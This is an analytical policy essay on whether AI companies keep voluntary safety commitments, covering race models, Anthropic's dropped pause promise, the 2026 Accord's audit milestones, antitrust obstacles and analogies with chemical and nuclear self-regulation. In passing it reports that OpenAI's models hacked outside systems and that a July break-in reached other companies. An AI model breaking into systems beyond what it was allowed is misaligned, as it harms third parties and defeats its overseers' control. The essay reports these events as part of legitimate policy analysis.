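The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fit this formula with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. A safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. As in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better in each round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Unlike in that game, two unsafe developers also do better than two safe ones, so they gain nothing from mutual restraint within a single round.

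The dilemma arises because the risk of ruin builds up over the race. Two developers that are always safe can expect 59 each in total, while two that are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Both therefore do better by being safe if the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent, though cutting corners still looks better in each round.

*To regulate or not* assumes that the risk falls only on the unsafe developer. If outsiders bear much of the harm, as in the argument for regulation, the public could face serious risk long before the companies had a selfish reason to agree on caution.

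Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. They measure the cost of that catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, L is a state's chance of losing if both choose the same strategy, and s is the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85. B is (1 − s) divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. Their thresholds are:

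- a state pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1
- a state pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the rivals are unequal, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

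The model has only two players, who each choose once, either to pause or to race. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Still, the model shows that rivalry alone doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise concludes that states face a trust dilemma, because the conditions that would make superintelligence a decisive weapon would also make a race for it dangerous. Nobody has measured the real payoffs for AI companies, so the premises have to be judged on less direct evidence.

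### What caution costs a company, and what it earns

In November 2026 Anthropic gave a rough idea of how much a developer gives up by holding back voluntarily. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour follows its developers' intentions). It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

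But Anthropic accepted that loss although no law required it to. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and that Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Companies can therefore show some restraint even while they compete.

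Competition may still limit how much restraint a company will accept alone. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. He calls the 14 days a first step, so Anthropic may be testing the idea before extending it. But we would also expect this difference if waiting puts a company at much less of a disadvantage when its rivals must wait too.

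Caution can also benefit a developer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the signing of the Accord that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei on how this works in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice just to get the job. Caution also improves a developer's reputation only when people can see it. A recruit can read a published policy but cannot tell whether the developer skipped a week of testing.

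### Who pays for the harm

July's break-in reached at least two companies that had no part in OpenAI's test. One was Hugging Face, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that another was Modal Labs. President Trump nevertheless trusts the developers, saying that they "understand that they have to self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation (CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026)).

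His confidence makes sense if executives expect a disaster to ruin their own companies, and they have a lot to lose. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and the damage to others could exceed that amount.

Liability could make the company take more of that damage into account. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each careless company did 5 units of harm. If courts made a careless company pay for more than 40 percent of its harm, the dilemma would become an assurance game, and above 60 percent, caution would be each company's best choice whatever the other did. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would rely on existing common law to compensate victims and add only transparency rules for the next few years. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it is not enough alone.

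Whether liability is enough depends on how much of the harm developers would pay for. Victims have to trace the damage to a particular developer, lawsuits take years, and a bankrupt company cannot pay in full. Insurers could make carelessness expensive sooner by charging higher premiums for it, but to set those premiums they would need a record of past losses, and there is none for an AI catastrophe. Liability and insurance are therefore likely to work better against frequent, moderate harms than against the rare disasters that most worry supporters of regulation.

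### Seeing, joining and staying

According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees had known about dangers that customers and rivals could not see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

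Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could see more than outsiders can now and supply the evidence that an assurance game requires. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei compares these evaluators to the federal supervisors stationed inside large American banks. But unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisors away, a developer can end or narrow the arrangement because it is voluntary.

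Developers that never promise restraint are few, but they have a disproportionate effect. The Accord already covers the best-known American developers, but a holdout gains most when everyone else is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a careless company earns 8 against a cautious rival and only 4 against a careless one. Amodei therefore prefers regulation, which "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). A US statute would still not bind developers that operate only in China.

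Companies that have made voluntary promises may also abandon them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that voluntary information sharing with the government will prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. Amodei similarly argued in 2025 that companies might have less incentive to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

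Repeated dealings give companies a reason to keep their word. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma again with each new model, and each stays cautious until the other cheats, then cuts corners for good. A company that cheats gains 2 units in that round (8 instead of 6) and loses 2 in every later round (4 instead of 6). Keeping the promise is the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent. If the rival needs two rounds to notice the cheating, that chance must be at least 71 percent, so secrecy weakens promises. Promises are also weaker when companies believe the next model could settle the race, for example by automating AI research and giving one of them an unbeatable lead, because they then have less reason to care about later rounds.

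The leading developers do cooperate repeatedly on some matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese competitors that try to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Copying harms all three, though, so none is tempted to break this arrangement the way it might be tempted to skip a safety test.

### Offers to slow down if rivals do

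Several company leaders have said they would accept limits if their rivals had to as well. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In September OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

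Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a law that bound everyone, because it would earn 6 instead of 4, so the offers do not establish that the companies are in an assurance game and need only a trusted agreement. Anthropic's offer goes further, since it implies that the company would not exploit a rival's caution, but a company that intended to cheat would say the same. The offers are therefore good evidence that these companies want common limits, but only weak evidence that they would keep to them without enforcement. Some leaders have made no such offer. According to CityNews, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

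### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree on restraint. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors (the "rule of reason"), but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and courts could see a joint pause on new models as one.

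Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this, because a losing defendant owes triple damages.

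The legal risk depends on how the companies cooperate. It is low if each slows down on its own. It rises if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can order pauses, and it is highest if they make a formal agreement with one another. Felstead notes that a pause works because of commitment, verification and consequences for cheating, and that these also prove an agreement exists. Companies that arrange detection and penalties among themselves to escape a prisoner's dilemma therefore create evidence against themselves.

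Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI have already been sued by four subscribers to their chatbots, who accused them on 18 September of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, mainly by exchanging public statements on 12 September. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

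Altman is right about much of the work, because each developer can admit evaluators, hire auditors and publish the results without any agreement on how fast to build. Holland & Knight advise companies to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A shared limit on the pace of development raises harder antitrust questions, and the government has offered little guidance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They invited comments from February to May 2026 but had issued no replacement when aicentral reviewed the matter in *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, urged the agencies to create safe harbours for joint work on AI safety. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs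 could still sue.

Congress could remove the obstacle in two ways. It could require frontier developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, which Felstead argues would largely eliminate the antitrust problem because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Or it could pass a narrow exemption that lets willing companies sign a contract with inspections and penalties, without imposing a duty on anyone. Large enough penalties could make that contract hold even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only among the companies that signed it.

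## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

If competition weakens voluntary restraint, companies will probably keep the easy promises and neglect or withdraw the burdensome ones. Leading AI developers have been making promises to governments since 2023, and parts of their record fit this prediction well. The public cannot tell whether much of the rest does, because the companies did not promise to show that they had acted.

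### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies made the same commitments that September, and Apple did so in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers with outside help, share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as disease and climate change.

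In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise about model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024, and backed their answers with sources and quotations. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's score is its share of yes answers.

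The 16 companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13 percent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

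The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that signed in September, 69 percent to 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's usual business practices already matched the commitments. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the pledge changed what a company did. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* raises the same doubt about the progress that Google and Salesforce reported.

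Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) test their models directly. They were also the only two that had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

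Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible given the company scores it reports. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. They scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92 percent, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had little to mark. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent.

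Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, yet a company that guards its weights well without disclosing it scores zero. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke about half their promises. Some companies have good reason not to disclose their security plans, since publishing them also helps thieves. Theft would hurt the company as well as the public, so I would be surprised if all eleven had neglected security.

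The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from detection. The average therefore measures how much of the pledge an outsider can confirm under a fairly lenient reading.

The commitments were vague, so it was hard to avoid reading them leniently. It is unclear, for example, what would count as "advancing privacy". The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose new model only matched the best existing one had arguably promised nothing about that model. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best.

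It was also unclear how long the commitments would last. The companies had said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they still intended to keep them, and only a handful would discuss it publicly. Inflection AI said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments.

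### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers made a promise that was easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

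The deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every component. This test is demanding, since a company that published a framework with one element missing would fail it. Counting only whether companies published a policy gives a better result, but still a poor one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and that twelve companies had published policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also count twelve. Even if all twelve were signatories, eight of the twenty had published nothing.

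Still, companies have written twelve frameworks since September 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first, and several states have based laws on them. The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date was easy to check, because anyone could look for the document and name the companies that had not published one. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold for danger and judges whether its model has crossed it.

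### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the template for many of these frameworks. In it, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, and to pause if it could not add them in time.

Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with pushing staff to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters went into service in May 2025 as part of a package called ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

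Anthropic also adjusted the policy when it proved inconvenient. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls in the change log, where they remain (Anthropic 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Few companies disclose such shortfalls voluntarily. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor.

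On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy places the most demanding safeguards in the industry-wide list and states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's main reason was that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

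The company gave two further reasons. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies remained ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time a study ended. Second, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so the government action that was supposed to take over from company policies had not come. Some of the later safeguards may have been impossible to achieve anyway. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

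In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later, but argued that people had relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", but still wanted Anthropic held to account for promising it. Thezvi concluded that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent." Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the new commitments "do still have some heft", mostly because they give outsiders more information about the risks.

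The fairest assessment I know of is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation. They point out that Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but later accepted it. They argue that a company that leaves such a promise in its policy while expecting to use the exceptions has a reason to play down the added risk of each new model.

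They also list commitments that Anthropic dropped. Under its old policy, once a model could do the full work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model fell short of this threshold but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with one that required AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so it had done much of what the old policy required anyway. But a threshold does little to restrain a company if the company changes it when a model gets close.

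Anthropic's policy is the clearest confirmation so far that companies withdraw promises that become a competitive disadvantage, although Anthropic acted on the expectation of competition alone. It concedes that the situation it describes, in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI had already revised its safety framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, whatever their rivals did.

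Yet Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, and in April gave the trust that elects most of its board the power to request outside reviews of them. It also postponed its training run in November, but no policy required this, and a government cannot plan on restraint that companies have not promised.

### What the six companies signed in September

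The Accord came out of a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Besides President Trump, the signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceXAI, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Five of these companies were in the study of the 2023 commitments and averaged 71 percent, well above the average for all the companies studied. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, and The Midas Project listed it among the companies that fell short on the Seoul commitments.

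National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out the four layers that each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes the problems
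- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them

This arrangement is sensible, and banks and listed companies have long used it. Anthropic and OpenAI conceded little, since they had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The government's position changed more. Eastland notes that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

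The Accord names no penalty, supervising agency or auditor. It does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, what the audit must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. It also does not require a board committee that receives an alarming report to hold back a model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, but had no common standard when they signed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

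Trump called the Accord "morally binding" that day and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how, since the Accord gives no company a right to inspect another. The text allows for later legislation, conceding that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

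### How to tell whether they keep it

On 3 December officials met the companies and the White House announced dates, which fixed one of the Accord's weaknesses. Some of the promises are worded more firmly than others. CNA reports that the companies "agreed" to the steps due on 31 December and "committed" to minimum standards by 31 January, but only "will aim to" carry out the board review. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully on the technical controls, for which the companies have promised only "a roadmap and timeline" this year.

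The White House has not defined success for any of these steps. The table shows the least a company could do and still say it has met a milestone, alongside evidence that should convince an outsider.

| Milestone | Due | The least that would pass | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Giving an existing team a new name | The team's leader, its size and its power to delay a release |
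| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A contract with any consultancy | The auditor's name, its access to unreleased models, and a fee that does not depend on its findings |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A list of aims | Dated steps, with a test for each control |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | A private document in the company's own words | Published standards precise enough for an auditor to fail the company |
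| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | An attempt to arrange a meeting | A meeting of directors without ties to management, and a summary of what they ordered |

The Accord sets five milestones for six companies, so an outsider could score it in February with 30 yes-or-no judgments, much as Wang and colleagues scored the earlier pledge. Scoring will again be difficult if the companies publish little. Three of that study's recommendations apply to the Accord almost unchanged: commitments should be precise, suited to the particular company, and publicly verifiable. The new dates make the commitments more precise, but it is unclear whether they suit Nvidia, which earns its money from chips and now has the same obligations as OpenAI.

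The order of the dates is also a problem. An auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to have finished auditing a frontier developer by the end of January, and the standards are due on the last day the committee can meet. The first board reviews will therefore rest mostly on what management tells the directors, and even full marks in February would show only that the companies had put the procedures in place. The better test will come when an auditor first reports a serious fault in a model that the company is about to release.

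### The chemical industry's pledge

Other industries have also made voluntary commitments. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws, and in 1988 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that bound members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters. Members reported on their own progress. The programme had no outside inspectors in its first decade and no explicit penalties.

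*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental program. It compared toxic emissions from roughly 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size, line of business and the toxicity of each chemical. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after joining.

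That does not prove that the programme did harm. Companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining, and might have improved slowly in any case. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this, using data up to 2001, and still found that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, though, they found that members had about two thirds fewer accidents.

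The difference makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly affect the neighbours. A voluntary programme can help companies do what is in their interest by spreading good practice, but fail where the benefit goes to outsiders. AI developers have a strong interest in stopping thieves and in keeping their agents from destroying customers' files, but a weaker interest in preventing a release that slightly raises the chance of an epidemic.

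Researchers could find this out only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic releases every year. No such data exist for AI. Wang and colleagues had to judge companies by what the companies chose to publish, and as things stand, anyone who studies the Accord will have to do the same.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Joseph Rees tells its early history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry, and this belief led them to take INPO seriously.

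INPO's inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, examine it for a week or two and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades in front of peers whose opinion they value. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. None of this is public, and INPO's defenders think the secrecy is why plant staff talk openly to its inspectors.

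The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56 percent of their possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. INPO was not the only cause of these improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its own rules in the same years, and utilities earned more from reactors that kept running.

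One case shows how much INPO depended on that regulator to penalise owners who did not act on its warnings. For years INPO's inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the owner kept promising to improve but did little. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed shut for two years. INPO then told the owner's board how badly management had responded to its warnings, and the top executives left.

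### When pledges have held

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts a useful test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Someone must be able to observe what a company does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. INPO could observe and question companies, and the NRC and the insurer supplied the consequences. In Responsible Care's first decade, its association could question members but had no inspectors or penalties. The 2023 and Seoul commitments let outsiders see part of what companies did, but gave them no way to demand justification or impose consequences.

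Companies also readily kept commitments that served their business, such as describing their models' abilities or preventing accidents in their own plants, and these needed little enforcement. They were less reliable when a promise protected other people or threatened to slow the company down. I can find no promise of that kind in this record that companies kept for long on goodwill alone. The sample is small, and it includes the nuclear power industry, which faces the risk of a meltdown.

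The Accord resembles INPO in its inspections, and the six companies have some reason to fear one another's mistakes, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they could lend one another inspectors and share their worst mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI will not want Google's engineers studying its unreleased models, and antitrust lawyers would worry if it let them. Outside auditors are the obvious substitute, provided the companies cannot replace the ones who find fault.

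The Accord has no regulator like the NRC, which could order the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down. CAISI tests models only by agreement, and the administration has not tied its export-control powers to the Accord. Even Illinois will enforce its audit requirement only with fines.

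## The argument that binding rules now would do more harm than good

A bad law could do more damage than a broken promise, so companies' weak record of keeping burdensome promises does not by itself justify a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson, much of the Trump administration and scholars at market-oriented think tanks expect a law passed now to be a bad one. Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

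Opponents of binding rules argue that legislators know too little about AI to write good ones, and that whatever they write will soon go out of date yet be hard to repeal. They say only the largest companies will be able to afford the compliance costs, so rules meant to restrain those companies will protect them from challengers. They also argue that slower development in America will give China an advantage, and that the country would run these risks for little gain because existing law already punishes the harms people fear.

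Few of the scholars who make this case oppose all legislation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports a single federal law that overrides state laws, on the grounds that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the November elections, argues that the threat of a presidential veto could push Congress towards light rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) would have Congress act only where existing laws demonstrably fall short. These scholars object mainly to detailed, rigid regulation, so the five claims have to be tested against particular kinds of rule.

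### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they do, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

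Opponents of early regulation rely on the first half of the dilemma. Londono warns that rigid rules could stifle AI before anyone fully understands its benefits. Experts also misjudge AI's effects. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) recalls the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in high demand, so a government that had closed training places on Hinton's advice would have left hospitals short of them.

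The second half of the dilemma supports the opposite conclusion. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). If so, the period in which change is easy may be short.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act offers evidence both for and against early regulation. In 1996 Congress gave online platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) credits that protection with helping to create the modern internet, but also blames it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. Thirty years later, courts are only beginning to find ways around it.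 The platforms became hard to control, as supporters of early regulation would predict. But Section 230 was itself an early law, and it has proved hard to change, as opponents would predict.

Whether to adopt a rule early depends on the probability p that the country will turn out to need it, the net benefit D of having had it early in that case, and the harm K that an unnecessary rule does before legislators repeal it. Acting early is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)K, that is, when p is greater than K/(K + D).

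If an unnecessary rule does 1 unit of harm a year and takes ten years to repeal, K is 10. If D is 40, legislators should then act early when they think the chance of needing the rule is above 20 percent. If the rule expires after two years unless they renew it, K falls to 2 and the threshold falls to just under 5 percent. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a weaker argument against rules that legislators can easily undo. Collingridge himself advised choosing options that are easy to correct. That advice also counts against leaving AI unregulated if some of the damage would be irreversible.

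### What legislators know, and how fast it dates

The federal government has little expertise of its own, and opponents of regulation argue that it could never afford the people needed to evaluate fast-changing models. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI*, Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models is worth $2 billion over five years, while CAISI has $15 million a year. That makes the partnership about 27 times as large per year. The shortage is real, but Congress could raise CAISI's budget. A law can also require developers to hire private auditors, as Illinois will.

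How much legislators need to know depends on the rule. They would have to know which methods of training safe models work before prescribing one, and researchers do not agree on that. They only need to define an incident to require incident reports, and they would learn more from those reports.

Regulations can also define their terms too broadly or too narrowly. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses AB 1018, a proposal to regulate automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. California's State Water Board warned that the bill could cover Excel workbooks. Illinois defined losing control of a frontier model so narrowly that the definition would not have covered July's break-in at Hugging Face.

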